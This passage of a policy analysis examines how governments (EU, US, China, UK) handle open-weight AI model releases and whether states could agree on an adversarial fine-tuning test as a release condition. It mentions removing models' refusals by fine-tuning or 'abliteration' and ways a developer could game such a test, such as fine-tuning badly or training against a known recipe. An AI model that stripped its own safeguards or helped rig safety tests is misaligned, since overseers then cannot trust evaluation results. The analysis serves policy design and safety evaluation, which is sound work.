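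This resembles the small-addition rule, but fewer models can serve as the baseline. A reference model released after the Code must have undergone a full risk assessment, and its developer must have reported to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The developer making the comparison must also have enough information that it could have done the assessment itself.

Being downloadable by anyone is therefore not enough to make Kimi K3 a reference. This partly solves the problem of the careless developer. Models that were on the market before the Code came out can qualify without a full assessment, but most are now much less capable than the strongest open models.

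By contrast, the Code's security rules do not require a developer to protect an unreleased model's weights if at least one model with public weights is more capable, even if nobody has tested that public model. This is reasonable as a rule about theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free.

### What developers must report, and when

In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model. A developer can skip this if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Evaluators need suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

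METR's methodology review of the gpt-oss test would not satisfy this requirement. SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned versions are closer to what the Code requires.

The developer must then send the AI Office a report with every result that matters for understanding the risk. The report must explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. Thinking Machines published nothing like this about Inkling's altered versions, although a regulator may see more than the public. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

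The reporting deadline is a weakness for open-weight models, because thousands of people may have copies of a model by the time officials read the report. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, and a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides a shorter one without delay. The Code commits developers not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable.

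Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. A recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so enforcement will probably do more to change how a company tests its next open model than to limit harm from one it has already released.

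### The US review of closed models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to set up a review of advanced models before release. The agencies were to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold.

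Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The aim is to give operators of critical infrastructure and other defenders a head start.

The order does not mention open weights, adversarial fine-tuning or biological risks. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers this consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary engagement.

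The framework that officials completed in August defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also contains a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

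The White House did not plan to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it still had not done so, so outsiders can't check the wording. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers worry that such rules could favour the dominant firms in the market.

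Leaving open models out makes some sense, because the review concentrates on the most advanced systems and open models usually trail them by several months. But a test can stop an open model from spreading only before the model is published. The state of the art also changes, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview may no longer qualify by the time someone publishes it, even though its ability to attack software would be just as dangerous.

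The framework exempts open models, but sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that it could include them in the future. Even then, a voluntary American programme would have little influence over Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

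### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI also tests models under agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a Homeland Security News Wire article about a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. These include both fields in OpenAI's test. But neither account describes CAISI fine-tuning a model as an attacker would, or any special procedure for weights that a company is about to publish.

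In the pilot run of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, almost one-third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing a terrorist act, despite the models' safeguards. The article recommends testing, before an open release, how well those safeguards resist "abliteration", a technique for editing refusals out of the weights. This would measure tamper resistance but not how much help the altered model could give.

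### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). At least four of them have published open weights. The accord is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

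Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but none of the commitments quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* mentions open weights or tests on modified models.

A company could include adversarial fine-tuning among its controls. If it does not, the auditor has no clear reason to object, because the auditor's task is to assess whether the existing controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set a single testing method or establish a common auditor.

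The accord fits closed models much better than open ones, because the companies promised to monitor their models during deployment as well as training. Meta published Muse Spark Open 16 days after signing. Almost any useful audit of that model had to happen before its release.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that its controls don't appear to apply to the broader industry. Thinking Machines, for example, did not sign it.

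The companies later committed at a 3 December meeting to hiring an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These standards could require adversarial fine-tuning before an open release, but the milestones CNA reports do not include it. A new federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

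### State law and a proposed trade

California's SB 53, a binding law that the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report on their assessments when they release a new model. It does not prescribe a fine-tuning test, but a developer that publishes weights would have to describe its own approach, which critics could compare with OpenAI's.

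*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes using antitrust law to link open releases to testing. Companies that want legal protection to cooperate on security would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk evaluations. The schedule would put evaluators under pressure to pass models on time, so the pass mark would need to be clear in advance.

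### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules matter here because Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open models. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to both open and closed models. But Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the measures dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

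More recent Chinese documents address severe risks more directly. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Chinese cybersecurity bodies published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 that September. Both are guidance, so neither obliges Z.ai or Moonshot to run an adversarial fine-tuning test before publishing a model.

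The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not enforce any law. In a post of 29 August 2025, it called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". It also warned that their release is irreversible and their safeguards are cheap to remove.

According to the post, managing these risks involves many open problems. It presents research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, who collaborated on *Deep Ignorance*. AISI's direct influence on developers comes mostly from voluntary work, including collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its published tests of GLM-5.2 show that it can examine an open model without the developer's permission, but only once the weights are public.

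Özcan and colleagues expected a British AI bill in 2025 that would probably resemble parts of the EU AI Act. The UK government's update on AI of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier models.

The table compares the main rules and programmes as of December 2026, except that the assessment of China's Interim Measures dates from July 2025.

| Rule or programme | Binding? | Tests on modified models | Who tests | Publication |
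|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, Code voluntary | fine-tuning named as an example | developer and usually outside evaluators | summary if necessary; full report goes to the AI Office |
| US order and August framework | voluntary | open models excluded | US government | benchmarks classified; framework unpublished |
| CAISI agreements | voluntary | not mentioned in the public accounts | CAISI | no duty on developers to publish safety results |
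| US accord of September 2026 | voluntary | not mentioned | company and outside auditor | no promise to publish in the quoted commitments |
| California's SB 53 | binding | not prescribed | developer | risk framework and summaries of assessments |
| China's Interim Measures | binding | little emphasis on testing advanced capabilities | no tester named for this purpose | no duty reported |
| UK AISI's work | voluntary | no set requirement | AISI | some results |

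## Could states adopt the test as a release criterion?

Published weights cross borders within minutes, so a rule that binds developers in one country gives little protection if someone elsewhere publishes an equally dangerous model. States could agree to bar developers from publishing a powerful model's weights until the model passes an adversarial fine-tuning test. That wording would settle very little, because the same model can pass or fail depending on how the tester runs the test.

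### What an agreed test must fix

A hypothetical model scores 48 on a test of dangerous abilities after fine-tuning on a small budget, and 56 after fine-tuning on a large one. Higher scores mean more danger, and a model passes if it scores below 54. The table lists what states would have to decide and how each decision could change whether the model passes.

| Item | How it could change the verdict |
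|---|---|
| Models covered | If the rule applies only above a certain amount of training computation and this model falls below it, nobody runs the test |
| Attacker budget | The model passes on the small budget and fails on the large one |
| Data and tools | If a web browser adds 7 points, the small-budget score rises to 55 and the model fails |
| Evaluations | If the model scores 58 on a second test, it fails a rule that it must pass both, but its average of 53 passes |
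| Comparison models | If a public model already scores 57, a rule that counts only added danger allows the release even at 56 |
| Pass mark | At 47 the model fails on both budgets, and at 57 it passes on both |
| Who decides | A developer using its overall judgement may release at 56, while an inspector bound by the mark may not |
| When to retest | If better methods add a point a month, a score of 48 reaches the mark in six months |

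The attacker's budget is probably the hardest part of the test to write into law. A sum in dollars buys more computing power as prices fall, and a fixed number of computing operations leaves out the attacker's skill and data. States could fix the number of operations, list the datasets and tools, and revise all of them on a set date. They could also require scores at several budgets, but they would still have to choose which score determines whether a model can be released. Using the score at a larger budget makes more sense, since one well-funded group can post its altered version for everybody else.

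Chance also affects the result. If the test has 108 questions, as ProtocolQA does, and each counts as an independent draw, the standard error of a score of 48% is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 108) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points

A model whose true score is 56 would then score below 54 about one time in three, just because of which questions the test included. Cutting the error to 1.5 points would take about 1,100 questions. States could instead require a margin, for example that the score plus 8 points be below 54. The invented model would then fail on either budget. The margin would prevent some false passes but also block more harmless models.

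Every state would need to see the pass mark before signing, because a government could hardly accept an undisclosed limit on its own companies. OpenAI kept its thresholds for High capability private when it tested gpt-oss.

### Checking a model before release

Until release, only the developer has the weights. Other states must either trust its report or send an inspector who can fine-tune the model.

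A developer that plans to publish a model's weights gives up little secrecy by letting a foreign inspector test the model a few weeks before release. The risk is more serious if the model fails, because the weights then stay private and the inspector has had access to something both valuable and dangerous. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises to reduce the chance of a leak, but the developer could then watch how they test.

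The inspector must also be sure that the developer publishes the same model it submitted. OpenAI tested an earlier version of gpt-oss than the one it published. This was reasonable in a company's own study, but an agreement that allowed it would let a developer submit a weaker version than the one it publishes.

A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, would close most of this gap. Changing even one weight changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The inspector would send the hash of the tested file to the other states, and anyone who downloaded the published model could compute its hash and compare the two. Developers often publish compressed copies as well, so the inspector would need to record a hash for each.

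A hash can't show whether the tester tried hard enough. A developer could pass its own test by deliberately fine-tuning the model badly. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from honest incompetence or a safe model, and a methodology review like METR's would probably miss it.

Inspectors avoid the problem if they do the fine-tuning themselves and do it well. States could check their skill by asking them to recover an ability that was deliberately suppressed in a model.

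A developer that knows the exact fine-tuning recipe in advance can also train its model to withstand that recipe but few others, much as Booster withstood only a weakened attack in the TamperBench study. Inspectors should therefore keep some of their methods secret until they have the weights.

Governments may cheat too. An inspector from the developer's own country may want a national champion to pass, and one from a rival country may want it to fail. Exaggerated danger is harder to expose than understated danger, because a model that fails stays private and only the developer can dispute the score. The agreement would need a right of appeal to an inspector from another state, who would test the same file.

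### Rerunning the test after release

Once a model has passed and the weights are public, any state with enough computing power can repeat the test, an advantage that inspectors of closed models don't have.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 48 and another state gets 56. The developer may have lied, or the second tester may have used a better method, since any test finds only a lower bound on what attackers can do. For the other state to tell which, the developer would have to deposit its data, settings and logs with the inspector before release. That state could then start by repeating the original procedure. If the repeat gives 56, the original report was wrong. If it gives 48 and only a newer method reaches 56, the agreed test is outdated.

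The prospect of exposure may deter cheating. If a developer gains G from a false pass, other states expose it with probability p, and the penalty is F, cheating pays on average when:

G > p × F

The penalty would have to exceed $125 million to deter a developer that stands to gain $100 million and has an 80% chance of being exposed. Public weights make exposure likely, but states still have to impose the penalty. If the developer's own government protects it, other states could restrict its sales in their markets or refuse to accept its tests of later models.

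A state that discovered a false pass after release could not recall the weights. It could still warn hospitals and software companies, tighten the screening of DNA orders and raise the standard for the developer's next model.

### Secret questions and a common scale

Two states can run the same test only if both have the test material. But realistic questions about pathogens or unpatched software flaws could help an attacker, and a rival's security services would want them. Leaked questions also lose their value as a test, because developers can train on them.

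Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing each country's AI safety institute, such as AISI in Britain, with its intelligence and biosecurity agencies. The institute would use classified knowledge to design its evaluations, then share structured guidance abroad without revealing sensitive details. They also recommend a body modelled on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry could affect compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

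The arrangement protects the secrets but leaves each country with a different test, and a 54 in one may not mean the same as a 54 in another. States could link the two scales by testing models that are already public. Suppose two such models score 40 and 60 in country A, and 50 and 65 in country B. A pass mark of 54 in A then corresponds to this mark in B:

50 + (54 − 40) × (65 − 50) / (60 − 40) = 60.5

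The conversion works only if both tests measure roughly the same ability. If A tested written knowledge and B tested laboratory troubleshooting, the conversion would be misleading, because gpt-oss did far better on written knowledge than on troubleshooting. Testing more public models would help show whether scores on the two tests are correlated.

### Small developers and altered models

The attacker budget in OpenAI's test was seven figures, so at least $1 million. That is almost a quarter of the roughly $4.2 million that training gpt-oss would have cost at the rental price assumed earlier. A university laboratory could spend more on such a test than on training its model.

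A cheap preliminary test would spare most small developers the full test. The tester could remove the model's refusals, run the evaluations and stop if the score was very low. Further training added only 2 to 9 points to gpt-oss's four main biology scores, so a model that scored 20 would be unlikely to reach 54, while one that scored 48 would need the full test. Public institutes could also help developers that lack a training system like OpenAI's by running the tests for them or lending them the data.

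The test would also be hard to apply to derivatives, the versions that other people make from a published model. Thousands are already in circulation, too many for anyone to test them all. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm.

Most derivative models don't need a test of their own. The original test already accounts for retraining on a certain budget, so it should roughly cover any derivative that costs less and uses similar data. A developer that spends more, or adds specialised biological data, would have to test the new version before publishing it. This rule would apply to the biology start-up in METR's example.

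The limit would have to apply to all training since the last test. Otherwise five companies could train the same model one after another, each staying just under the limit, and no one would have to test it again. Hosting sites could ask uploaders which model they started from and how much they trained it. An anonymous uploader could lie or use another site, so the rule would mainly affect companies that care about their reputation or their legal position.

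### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed Silicon Valley. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The industry's letter against prohibiting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July, and the full text is on Microsoft's website. NVIDIA's copy of the first version lists 25 signatories. The trade publication PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that both offer mostly closed models.

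Much of the signatories' case is economic. Open models let a hospital or a start-up adapt an advanced system without training one from scratch, keep its own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but think more people should be able to examine models and fix their weaknesses.

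The letter does not rule out a release test. Its signatories oppose prohibition but endorse "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and they want governments to invest in shared evaluation frameworks. However, they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while an adversarial fine-tuning test is meant to stop a release before anyone is harmed. A company could therefore sign the letter and support the test as a source of information, but oppose requiring models to pass it before release.

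Dario Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks. He spoke favourably of exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He argued that the tests should be used to find out whether open models pose a greater risk. His main example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

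Amodei also accepted that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. But in the same post he asked the US to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on distillation by Chinese companies. His reasons are about security, but the requests make it harder to persuade Beijing that a shared test isn't another way of holding China back.

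### Who would gain from an American test

Companies that sell access to closed models compete with developers that give theirs away. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Amodei says protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal.

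His proposal would also apply to Anthropic's closed models, which is a point in its favour. But a test of fine-tuned weights would burden companies much more if they publish their weights. These include many of China's leading developers, so the rule would affect Chinese companies heavily even if that was not the intention.

OpenAI's position is more complicated because it designed the test, has published open weights and signed the July letter, but most of its products are closed. If every developer had to use OpenAI's questions and software, OpenAI would know the test better than its competitors and could prepare its own models for it. But if developers tested themselves, those less skilled at fine-tuning would be more likely to pass, which would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Its training system might bring the invented model to 56, while a less capable company reached only 48 with the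 same weights and passed.

An independent tester who applied the same methods to everyone would remove both advantages. OpenAI's published method could still be a starting point, but states would need to write new questions, choose the budget themselves and let experts from several countries try to beat the first results. Otherwise Chinese officials would have good reason to see the test as an entry requirement set by an American company for a market it competes in.

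Comments from U.S. officials may reinforce that impression. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of establishing "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" for AI and then rolling them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

### What governments want

The American and Chinese governments both partly support open models. The White House left them out of its August testing framework, but it has been considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to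 keep their lead. A government that relies on staying ahead has less reason to accept limits on its own releases.

Xi Jinping has presented open models as a form of international cooperation. In July he urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, offered help to developing nations and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes this as an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems. China would lose some of the influence it gains from open models if it had to withhold its best ones.

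Either government may also keep a model private for strategic reasons. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues thought that the US might encourage open releases below a certain capability level and protect its most advanced models as national security assets. They also said Beijing might restrict its companies' releases to protect national interests. If both did so, the strongest models would stay closed without any agreement on safety, but either government could reverse its policy at any time.

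Countries without a leading developer of their own have the most to lose from a badly designed rule. Their companies and universities can adapt an open model freely, whereas a closed one leaves them dependent on a foreign supplier's prices and permission. These countries also face the cyberattacks and outbreaks that a dangerous release might cause, often with fewer resources to respond. They would have good reason to ask for a say in setting the pass mark and for hosted access to any model that fails.

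France also has a stake as a producer of open models. Özcan and colleagues describe Mistral's open models as part of France's effort to gain sovereignty in AI.

### Releasing a model in tiers

With a pass mark of 54, models scoring 53 and 55 would be treated very differently, although the test is barely precise enough to distinguish them. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety instead. Most models would remain freely downloadable. A model that exceeded the safety threshold but was valuable to science could go only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights.

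The comparison with health data has a weakness. A researcher who leaks one extract exposes part of a database, but a researcher who leaks a model's weights has in effect published the model. If each of n recipients has a probability q of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. The middle tier is therefore safest when the weights stay on a guarded server and researchers work with them there.

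Thinking Machines takes a similar approach, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Defenders might get early access to find and repair weaknesses, and vetted safety researchers might study the weights directly. The company argues that a model too risky to publish today may become safer to release as defences improve. This is plausible for software flaws that companies can patch within months, but much less plausible for biology if Amodei is right about how long defences take.

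Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access. A state that depends on open models might find a tiered agreement easier to sign than a ban, since failing the test would not always mean losing all access. But someone would still have to decide who counts as a verified researcher, and a Chinese university may not trust an American company to make that decision.

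### Where states are talking

Government testers already cooperate to some extent. An international network of AI institutes has run joint testing exercises, one of which produced *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the paper that includes the experiment on removing agents' tools. The participants mainly compared methods, which is useful preparation for a common test, but did not set conditions for releasing a model. Özcan and colleagues think the network could help establish common standards, but note that its members have different priorities, with Britain concentrating on frontier risks and Singapore more on particular applications.

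The British and American institutes have also tested Kimi K3 together. The news site Forkast reports that they warned of its significant cyber capabilities four days before Moonshot published the weights. If that date is right, the release went ahead as planned despite a public warning from two governments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives governments a shared account of the science but does not set release rules. Negotiators could use it to agree on the evidence before they debate what to permit. Political agreement has been harder to reach. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories backed the declaration from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, but the US and the UK did not sign. The declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the specific risks of advanced models.

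The US–China dialogue would matter most, because so many of the strongest models come from those two countries. The governments agreed to it during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry similarly described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

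Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could cover adversarial fine-tuning, though he did not mention it or open weights.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might manage a system for reporting incidents but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that even an incident channel would require both countries to make companies report serious incidents and to agree on a threshold for alerting the other side. A common release test would require agreement on far more than one threshold.

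On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due that month and said that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the summit there, Trump said that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A new US restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect the day they met.

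### Treaty, standard or mutual recognition

States could write an agreed test into a treaty, publish it as a technical standard, or keep their own tests and recognise each other's results. The table applies each option to the invented model, assuming that country A tests with the small budget and country B with the large one unless they agree otherwise.

| Form | What states agree on | Result for the invented model |
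|---|---|---|
| Treaty condition | method, pass mark and a duty to stop a release that fails | if the treaty sets the large budget, the model scores 56 and stays private |
| Technical standard | method and form of the report | everyone sees 48 and 56, and each country sets its own rule |
| Mutual recognition | accepting each other's verdicts | the developer goes to country A, scores 48 and publishes |

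Only a treaty would create the release condition described at the start of this section. It would need inspectors, appeals, penalties and a way to update the test without renegotiating the whole treaty. Trump's statement in Shenzhen makes it hard to imagine the current American administration signing one. If the US or China stayed out, its developers could still publish weights that anyone in the member states could download.

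Mutual recognition suits ordinary products better than open-weight models. A manufacturer whose device passes in one country can sell it in another without repeating the test, and a country that doubts the result can keep the device out. But once an open-weight model passes in country A and is released, people in country B can download it whether or not B accepts the result. Recognising each other's passes would therefore do little for safety, and it would give developers a reason to choose the most lenient tester. Recognising failures would help, because a failing score of 56 in B would stop a release in A. However, it would also give each state a veto over the other's companies, which Washington and Beijing would probably resist as strongly as a treaty.

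A technical standard requires less of governments, since each keeps the final decision. Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal global mechanisms such as ISO certification, but warn that these are slow compared with AI development. They suggest that safety institutes develop thresholds and clearly documented testing methods in the meantime. A standard would make a score of 48 mean the same thing in both countries, though it would not stop a determined developer or a permissive government. Regulators could also cite it in their own rules, as the EU could in its code of practice.

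The US and China could try out such a standard on models that are already public. Each could fine-tune gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 using the same written instructions, budget and set of harmless questions, and then exchange the scores. Neither would have to reveal unreleased weights or classified test material. If the two teams' scores differed by eight points, as they do for the invented model, the method would not be ready to use for release decisions.
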